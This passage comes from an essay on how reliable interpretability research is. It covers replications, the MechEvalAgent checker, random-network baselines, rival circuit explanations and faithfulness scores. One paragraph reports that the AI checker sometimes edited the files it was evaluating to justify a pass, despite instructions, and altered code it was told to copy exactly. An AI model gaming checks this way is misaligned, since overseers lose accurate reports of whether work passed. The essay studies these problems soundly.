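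Haiku may still plan, since it is probably far larger than any of the models in that study. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used circuit-tracer to look for planning in open models, and *Planning or Improvisation?* cites their finding that planning gets stronger as models grow. But size can't be the only factor if Gemma 2 9B plans at the line break and Llama 3.1 8B, nearly as large, does not. Training presumably matters too, and outsiders know little about how Anthropic trained Haiku.

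In the introspection experiments, Anthropic's researchers added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the thought and named it on about 20% of trials. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports an attempt to repeat this on one of the largest open models, with no successes in 400 trials. The model wrote sensibly but did not mention the concept when the added pattern was weak, and named the concept but wrote nonsense when it was strong.

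This failure counts against the idea that any sufficiently large model trained as an assistant can introspect in this sense, but it is much weaker evidence about Claude. The replicator could run only a compressed version of Llama, tested two concepts, and used different software to add the patterns, any of which could explain the failure. The post suggests that something in Anthropic's training might also explain the different results.

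*Introspection or entropy?* re-examines the effect in several open models. In the comments on the Llama post, one reader summarized the paper's explanation as changes in the model's uncertainty about its next word, together with information leaking from the context. The reader and the replicator agreed that running the same test on Claude would settle the question, but neither could do so because, as the replicator wrote, "only someone at Anthropic could run it".

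*Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, a course project, repeated another of the introspection experiments. It told the model to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated concept such as blood. Like Claude, Gemma represented the concept more strongly when told to think about it, but the effect was much weaker than in Claude. Renting the computer cost about $50, and the project reused the original paper's prompts, 50 concepts and 50 sentences.

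The hard part of the replication was making choices that the paper's plots did not show. The original method for extracting a concept's pattern worked poorly on Gemma, so the replicator devised another. The replicator's first method for choosing sparse autoencoder features guaranteed a baseline of zero, whatever the model did. The replicator also couldn't tell what the shaded bands in the original plots meant. If they showed the spread of the data, Gemma's effect was much weaker than Claude's, but if they showed the uncertainty of the average, the results might match closely. A sentence in the caption defining the bands would have helped this replication more than an interactive version of the plot.

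Developers could lower the barrier without releasing their models if they ran tests that outsiders design. Anthropic did this on a small scale when it added analyses to its 2026 workspace paper after comments from Dehaene and Naccache. Critics would have to trust the company to run the tests properly and publish unwelcome results, but they could at least choose the tests.

### Thirty research outputs and an automated checker

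Replications of famous papers reveal little about ordinary ones, which people rarely repeat. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a piece of interpretability research, runs its code and fills in a checklist. They tested it on a more varied set of 30 research outputs. AI agents produced ten by repeating published studies and ten by investigating open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. The other ten were human-written code repositories from published projects.

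The checklist has three parts. Coherence covers whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the authors report uncertainty. Reproducibility covers whether the code runs and does the calculation described, and whether a new attempt gives results within 5% of the originals. Generalizability covers whether the finding holds in at least one new example and on another model, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

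In the new attempt, an agent repeats the work using the plan and the code. It isn't allowed to read the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. A second agent then compares the two sets of results. Readers of an interactive article do see the authors' labels, which can influence their conclusions.

More than 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. People using the same checklist found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the people had missed. Its verdicts matched theirs more than 80% of the time.

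| | Agents repeating studies | Agents on open questions | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of checks passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Did not properly report uncertainty | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Agreement between people and MechEvalAgent | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average time a person needed | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

Some of the problems are easy for anyone to confirm. One human-written repository included a notebook that would not open because its file lacked closing braces. Another lacked the code for two sets of experiments reported in its paper. In one of the agents' own replications, the score for a circuit was 0.72 instead of 0.66 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, an undocumented choice. In another, the report said the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

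People took 2.2 hours on average to check each output, whereas MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes for the agents' work and about an hour for human-written repositories. A reviewer with five papers might well find half an hour for each but not three hours, so few interpretability papers will ever get a check like this if people have to do it.

### How much the failure rates mean

Two-thirds of the outputs behind the 90% figure came from AI agents working for the study, and no journal or conference had accepted them. The ten human-written repositories are a small sample that the study's researchers chose. The figure therefore doesn't show that 90% of interpretability research fails to reproduce.

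Some of the reproducibility items also have little to do with whether a result can be reproduced. One fails any output in which a block of code repeats another block's calculation without adding anything, which is untidy but doesn't make a finding false. The people and MechEvalAgent agreed on this item only 30% to 40% of the time, mostly because the agent penalized copied code that the people thought acceptable.

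The scoring was also strict, because Bai and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and counted a single failed run as a failure. If the runs were independent, an item that passes 90% of the time would fail 27% of the time, since 0.9³ is about 0.73. Small error rates also add up across the ten reproducibility items. If a flawless project had a 97% chance of passing each item on each run, which would be fairly consistent with the stability the study reports, it would have about a 40% chance (0.97³⁰) of passing everything, so about 60% of flawless projects would show at least one failure. Errors probably cluster on the same projects and items, which would inflate the failure rate less.

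A looser rule, which required two failed runs out of three, raised pass rates and brought agreement with people to 89.4%. The strict rule had overstated how many projects had problems, but the most common problems were the same under both rules. Reporting uncertainty was still the most common failure, at 80% of outputs, followed by problems with code quality.

The human side of the comparison is weaker because the three experts were study authors and only one of them assessed each output, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed. The same experts rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5. The evidence for the 51 extra problems also depends on those ratings, although anyone can check the more specific problems in the released code.

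Agreement above 80% is also less impressive than it sounds. About three-quarters of the checks passed, and people recorded fewer problems than the agent did, so a checker that passed everything would have agreed with the people at least three-quarters of the time without finding any problems. The 67 of 87 figure is a better measure of what MechEvalAgent can do.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many problems the people and the agent both missed. If they found problems independently, and all the reported problems were real, that number is about 15 (20 × 51 / 67). The true number is probably higher, because both used the same checklist and would tend to miss whatever it left out.

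### What changes when the checker is an AI agent

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of their system. One could read only the written report, and the other could see the code but not run it. Agreement with people fell to about 45% on average for both. This result is the most relevant to publication formats because it suggests that an agent needs working code and data to judge research well.

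This comparison may exaggerate the value of running code. The restricted versions marked far too many items as failed, and some items were about whether the code ran, which those versions could not check. They may have failed such items because they couldn't confirm them, rather than because they found something wrong. A "cannot tell" option on the checklist would have separated the two cases.

Agents and people need different things from a publication. Sliders and hover labels exist because people can't take in thousands of numbers at once, but an agent can load the numbers directly. To check an attribution graph, it would need the model and transcoder versions, the graph before pruning, the list of features in each group, and all the prompts, including those on which the method failed. The files behind an interactive figure already contain much of this, so authors could publish it with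 little extra work.

One weakness of interactive formats is that few people use them to test a claim. AI agents could run such tests on every paper, but copies of the same agent would tend to miss the same problems, so their checks would not be independent. Using agents from different companies or giving them different instructions might help.

Agents also make mistakes that a careful person would not. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, so its developers restricted its access and monitored the files for changes. It also sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly, and tended to give a pass when the checklist was ambiguous. Authors and conferences would need to see both the agent's verdict and a record of what it ran, which MechEvalAgent saves in a notebook.

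A harder problem is that an agent may have memorized the published result. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it work out what each component did in six published circuits. It made 6,382 tool calls, and its descriptions matched those of the human researchers fairly well. But when they asked Claude about the best-known circuit, it recited the components and their functions without running any experiments, so an agent that appears to replicate this circuit may be recalling the paper.

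The researchers tested whether the agent was relying on memory alone by mixing increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results. If it was, the noise should not have affected its accuracy. Accuracy changed little at first but dropped clearly once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent must have used the evidence to some extent. The result at lower noise levels is ambiguous, because the agent might have been drawing on memory or picking out the pattern despite the noise. The test used only one circuit, and newer models may remember more papers.

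Matching the published answer is also a doubtful goal because that answer may be wrong. An earlier paper had labelled one component of a small model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word piece just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Grading the agent against the published label would have penalized it for a finding that this check supported.

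One proposed test doesn't need a published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On five of the tasks, the groups of components that human researchers had published did better on this test than random groups, and the agent's groups usually scored in between. The test checks whether components belong together, not what they do, so a group could pass with the wrong label. But it does measure the model itself, which an agent can't do from memory.

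### Newer tools and where the results go

Tools for repeating interpretability work have improved quickly. Lin and colleagues describe MechInterp-Replication, a project that lets a person ask a coding agent to replicate a named paper on a chosen open model and submit the results. Its creator, Zach Goldfine, was still taking an interpretability course when he used it to produce a draft replication of Anthropic's emotion concepts paper on six open models. Neuronpedia has also started a public map of interpretability tools, papers and replications, so people can check whether someone has already repeated a result.

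Second Look Research, a group that repeats AI safety studies, ran a replication fellowship in the summer of 2026. The group reports in *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* that a paper's code was sometimes incomplete, used different settings from the paper, or was not public. Once the group had a working version, trying another model took one command or one request to Claude and cost up to $5,000. Writing up the findings could take longer than the engineering.

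Its plan is to keep rerunning selected experiments as new models come out. This should work well for experiments on a model's behaviour, which only require sending it prompts. Tests of a closed model's internal activity will still depend on its developer. A commenter pointed out that some experiments stop working after publication, because newer models have been trained on descriptions of them and respond to the scenario with suspicion.

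Replications can also disagree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later concluded that both were partly right, and that their results couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. Someone who had read only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to suspect a problem, even if it had interactive figures.

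Lan and colleagues want a shared platform for failed replications, partial results and criticisms, which are now scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. For example, the Llama and Gemma replications of the introspection experiments both appeared as forum posts, which a reader of Anthropic's original article could easily miss.

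## When the evidence is shown accurately and the explanation is still wrong

An interactive article's explanation can be wrong even if the article loads properly, its code runs and careful readers can reproduce every number. The Dallas graph accurately records what the software computed, but whether Claude works the way the labels suggest depends on the method used to produce the graph. The fifth premise, that what readers see or recompute bears on the article's claim, can therefore fail even when the other four hold.

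The lookup tables in attribution graphs of addition, for instance, may come from how researchers train transcoders rather than from the model. Researchers can check whether a method creates the results it reports by running it on a network that has nothing to find.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity supposedly predicted the emotional content. Anyone who re-ran that analysis on the same scans would have found the same spots, but the conclusion was wrong because the analysis tested many locations without allowing for the number that would pass by luck. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will flag about 50 of 1,000 locations that contain only noise.

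*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In its simplest demonstration, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activity, to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe did better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still detect traces of words like "awful".

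The proposed remedy is to compare the real network with random ones instead of with guessing. Researchers apply their method to the real network and record a score, such as the probe's accuracy. They then apply it to B copies with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

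The researchers tried this with 100 random copies on three tasks. At judging sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. At identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the activity of a small language model called Pythia-160M. The model's stored representations of the words accounted for about 45% of the variation before any layer processed them. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers kept it higher and clearly beat the random ones in the last few layers. The claim that the model builds a map of the world would therefore be partly right, but much of the location information is already in the stored word representations.

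The failed test shows that this probe, which read an average over each whole sentence, was poor evidence that BERT has a representation of sentiment, though BERT may still have one. The probe's accuracy figure was correct, and an executable article would have reproduced it.

Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained them on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with randomized weights, then had a language model write and test a label for 100 features from each. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores did fall to nearly chance when each word got a new random code every time it appeared, so the test had some value.

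Features from random models mostly fired on one word or a few particular words, whereas those from the later layers of trained models fired on a wider range. The scores didn't reflect this difference, but someone who opened 20 dashboards of each kind might well notice it. So a display can show more than a score does, but only if it includes the random model's features for comparison.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has to learn when each feature should fire and which direction it should represent. The researchers fixed one or the other at random values, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start. If high scores require real learning, these versions should have scored much lower.

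| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the model's activity captured | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The most lenient version is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so each could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An autoencoder can learn a good deal within that limit, so this version's high scores are not very surprising.

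A second experiment avoids this objection because the right answer was known. Korznikov and colleagues invented 3,200 features, made some much more common than others, and mixed them into artificial activity with 100 dimensions. They then trained four popular types of autoencoder on it. All four captured about 71% of the variation, so a reader who saw only that figure could not have told which type worked best. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. In an easier test with equally common features, the fourth type found almost all of them and the others found almost none.

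### Several explanations for one behaviour

A method can also find a real mechanism and miss another that does the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A researcher who removes B sees that the network still works and concludes that A is the circuit. Another removes A and concludes that B is the circuit. Each could publish an accurate interactive figure of a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly.

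The two explanations are equally simple, so a researcher can't choose between them by picking the simpler one. Different interventions can rule out both. When X is 0, forcing A to 1 makes the output 1, which contradicts the claim that only B matters. Forcing B to 1 instead also makes the output 1, which contradicts the claim that only A matters. That leaves only the circuit containing both units. It was obvious which interventions to try in this case, but in a large network it usually isn't.

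In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, to see how many explanations can fit one behaviour. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could stand for logical steps in an average of 536 consistent ways, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

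They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for computing XOR and looking for parts of the network that behaved like the steps of each, including under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. So two different accounts of how the network works passed a strict causal test.

These totals overstate the number of different explanations, because Méloux and colleagues counted the same algorithm in a different set of neurons as a rival explanation. The networks also had more neurons than the task required. When each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. But the number fell when the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once, up to about four tasks. Language models do an enormous number of tasks, so their behavior may have fewer rival explanations. Méloux and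 colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. In a somewhat larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and this doesn't trouble them much. If a researcher only wants to predict or steer a model on familiar inputs, any circuit that works is good enough. It matters more if the researcher claims the model does something in one particular way. Suppose a developer removes circuit A because it produces dangerous instructions. If circuit B can produce them too, the developer has been falsely reassured, even though the figure showed circuit A accurately.

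Features have a similar problem, because the ones an autoencoder learns depend partly on its seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds, then matched up their features as closely as possible. They counted two features as the same if the features fired for similar reasons and stood for similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both. By this standard, two autoencoders for Pythia-160M with 32,000 features each shared 42% of them, and two for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each shared 30%.

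Some of the features that appeared in only one autoencoder were meaningful. One that Paulo and Belrose chose as an illustration responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its closest match under the other seed responded to fragments of words. Across the nine autoencoders they trained, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Features that recurred tended to have better labels, though, and an older type of autoencoder gave more stable results.

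Even a completely accurate dashboard for the Supreme Court feature would be good evidence only that the model's activity contains this pattern. It would be weak evidence that the pattern is a component of the model's own computation. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than as a list of the features it "truly" uses. The Texas step in the Dallas claim has stronger support, because Arora and colleagues found a similar step in another model without using an autoencoder or transcoder.

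### Pictures that can show anything

Researchers can also rig feature visualizations, the pictures that Distill's Circuits articles relied on. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a few units to a standard image recognition network. One of these distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy. When the network received a photograph, one altered unit responded to feathers as before. When someone tried to visualize that unit, the added circuitry changed its response, and the picture showed a doughnut.

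They manipulated the visualizations of every unit in the last layer, and could make them show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second technique, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly identical pictures, with no loss of accuracy. A reader could regenerate all these pictures from the released weights without learning anything about what the units do.

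Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered network, since nobody suspects that Distill articles relied on such tricks. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations it produced were no more similar to those from cat photographs than activations from photographs of unrelated things were. This test covered only visualizations of last-layer units. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a visualization can't in general guarantee a correct prediction of how a unit responds to other inputs, because it shows where the response is strongest, and you can infer very little about the rest of a function from its highest point.

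These results can be consistent with those of Borowski and colleagues, whose participants did much better with synthetic images than with none. A clue can be useful on average in ordinary networks without guaranteeing anything about a particular unit. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations for exploration, but not to confirm a claim.

### Higher scores for worse circuits

Circuit diagrams often come with a faithfulness score, which is supposed to help readers catch attractive but wrong explanations. Researchers calculate it by keeping the circuit and replacing the rest of the model's signals with those from another prompt, their average over many prompts, or zeros. The score is high if the output stays close to the intact model's.

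In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a circuit with a higher score is really better. They scored pairs of equal-sized circuits on 100 prompts, then used another 100 to measure how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. For the year-range completion task, which Goodfire also studied, they accepted any valid year. In 13% to 24% of pairs of circuits found by four automatic methods in language models, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on the new prompts.

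The score's reliability depended heavily on the kind of replacement. In a separate set of circuits, which the researchers made by editing published ones, the score for the year task ranked the worse circuit higher in 4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from another prompt, and in 53% when they were zeros. With zeros, the circuits wrongly ranked higher were on average 26 percentage points worse.

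Geng and colleagues think the replacements partly cause the wrong rankings. The components in the circuit receive inputs they would never get in the intact model, so a circuit can score well because it works well on unusual inputs. When they restored some of the normal signals in 100 of the most persistent cases, the ranking became correct in 96.

Part of the disagreement would exist without any such distortion, because the score compares the probabilities of all possible outputs, while the check on new prompts uses only the final answer. The check also relies on replacement signals, so it doesn't show the mechanism directly either. But it measures something most readers would expect a faithful circuit to do. A faithfulness score beside a diagram is an accurate measurement of a modified model. Re-running the code will confirm the score but won't show whether another circuit deserved a higher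 one.

### What better evidence would look like on the page

Several of these papers recommend standards of evidence, some of which are already on MechEvalAgent's checklist. Four of these standards would do most to close the gap between the evidence displayed and the claim. An interactive or executable article can accommodate some of the four better than others.

Random baselines would be easy to include. A switch beside each dashboard could replace the trained model's features with those from a randomized model. The article could also mix the two kinds and ask readers to tell them apart. If they can't, a feature looking meaningful is no evidence for the claim. An executable version could let readers generate more random copies and see how the p-value changes.

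The amount of compute needed depends on the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some baselines, such as shuffling the labels or rotating the model's activity in a random direction, need no new training. Autoencoders do need training, and each one took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one high-end processor, so 20 random versions would take about ten days on the same processor.

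Authors also have to choose a baseline that fits the claim. Scrambling all of Claude's weights would be a useless control for the Dallas claim, because the scrambled model would not answer "Austin". A better control would keep the weights unchanged and pick random groups of features that are as active and influential as the "Texas" group. If swapping those groups for features from the Oakland prompt also produced "Sacramento", the label "Texas" would not explain the result.

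Another proposal is to state predictions before running an intervention. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, complain that AI researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely predict their findings. They contrast this with Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Others found the moth more than four decades later. The prediction was impressive because it was specific and Darwin could not have fitted it to the result.

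A page could show a dated prediction next to each intervention, such as "Sacramento" for the swap from Texas to California, and link to a copy in a repository where the authors can't change it. It should include predictions that failed, which a web page has room for. The figure could also hide each result until the reader has made a guess, which would show readers how much of the outcome they can predict from the explanation. However, the date is only as trustworthy as the repository, and authors could still run an experiment privately before registering a prediction.

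Held-out prompts are ones that researchers did not use while building the explanation. If they choose a circuit and test it on the same prompts, the circuit may fit peculiarities of those prompts. Readers can try new prompts in a live demo, but they tend to choose familiar examples, and their results are usually lost when they close the page. An article could draw new prompts from a template every time it runs and keep a public count of how often the claimed step appears. For example, it could pick a random city and ask for the capital of its state. A fixed set of hidden prompts works only once, because later researchers can tune their methods to it after publication.

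This approach works for open models. For Claude, an outsider could write the prompts and keep them secret from Anthropic until the labels were final.

Tests across seeds and models are the hardest to include in an article, because someone has to train or obtain every version. Biderman and colleagues note that most circuit studies cover one model, often at a single point in its training. An article could display the results simply, with a menu that redraws the same figure for each version or a row of small copies for comparison. For an autoencoder feature, even three or four seeds would show whether it reliably appears.

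But authors first have to say what should stay the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to one in another:

- It does the same job.
- It sits in a similar place, such as the middle layers.
- It appears at a similar point in training.
- It connects to other components in the same way.
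- It occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activity.

A claim can hold in some of these ways but not in others. Trott tested this by looking for previous-token heads in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine seeds each. The heads appeared in all of the models after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every seed and size accounted for 95% of the variation in the strength of the strongest head during training. The layer in which the heads appeared varied much more.

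If someone had studied one seed and published the head's exact location, the finding would have described only that seed. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't prove what they do, and different seeds of one model family are an easy test of whether a finding generalizes. Still, authors can use the result to decide how to word their claims. For example, the Dallas circuit seems to do a similar job in Claude, Gemma and Llama, with similar connections between the steps, but nobody has shown that it develops at the same point in training or is in the same place.

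### Whether exploratory work should be exempt

Many researchers would object that these standards suit the end of an investigation but would stifle early work. Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. Biologists had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells. Chemists recorded spectral lines long before Bohr used them to work out how electrons orbit atoms.

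The critics largely agree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that aims to generate hypotheses, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualizations for this purpose. Interactive figures are probably also most useful for generating hypotheses, because someone exploring a graph with no particular claim in mind may notice a pattern that nobody thought to test.

The reply is sound as long as the label stays attached to the work. An article could put the label inside the figure, so that it also appears in screenshots and shared links. Authors would also have to match their wording to the label. In exploratory work, they could write "these features might represent Texas" but not "the model first represents Texas", which presents a hypothesis as a conclusion. Sharkey and colleagues complain about this problem.

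A quick baseline is still useful when the work is labeled exploratory. The BERT illusion study suggests that without one, a researcher may spend months on a pattern that any direction would have produced. The prompts that suggested a hypothesis also can't be used to test it, even if the authors describe them openly. Someone has to do the confirmatory work eventually, and a lab that publishes mostly exploratory notes is relying on others to do it.

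### Proof without understanding

In a machine-checked proof, a program confirms that every step, written in a formal language, follows from the ones before. A person who can't follow the argument can run the program and learn that the theorem is true, provided the program works and the formal statement means what it is meant to. An interactive article has almost the opposite strengths, because it can leave a reader with a clear idea of how a model works but no way of knowing whether that idea is right.

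*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied how to combine proof with mechanistic interpretability. The team trained 151 tiny language models to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. This method soon becomes infeasible for larger models, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length.

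Understanding how a model works can make a proof about its accuracy shorter. The researchers worked out that a model attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. They used this to write computer-assisted proofs. Each combines a written argument that a certain calculation never overstates the model's accuracy with the calculation itself, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a particular model.

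| Proof | Understanding used | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | None | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Try a reduced set of inputs | Which parts of the model matter | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof | The full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Shorter proof with a cruder approximation | The full explanation | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than trying every input and still guarantees 95%. The shorter proofs guarantee less because they use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. This is attractive because a wrong explanation can weaken a guarantee but can't make it false. Gross and colleagues also found that guarantees tended to be stronger for models that matched the explanation more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, accordingly treat compact proofs as a way to grade an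 explanation's accuracy and simplicity. The grade is rough, though, because it also depends on how carefully the proof handles the errors, which differs between the last two rows of the table even though both use the same explanation.

A proof like this could work well in an executable article. The calculation in the second row would take an ordinary laptop less than a second, so readers could press a button to check the guarantee for any of the 151 models. They would still have to read the written argument or trust it, unless someone had also written it in a formal language. An animation of the model attending to the largest number could sit beside the button, and readers could use either without the other.

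Nobody has produced such a proof for a model anywhere near the size of Claude. Each approximation in a proof introduces a small error, and researchers who don't understand how the errors combine have to assume the worst case. Even in a model with one layer, this reduced some guarantees to almost nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a narrower approach, using existing verification software to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model across a whole range of inputs, not just the ones tested. This guarantee covers only the circuit's outputs, so it doesn't establish whether another circuit would do as well or whether the labels on the circuit's parts are right.
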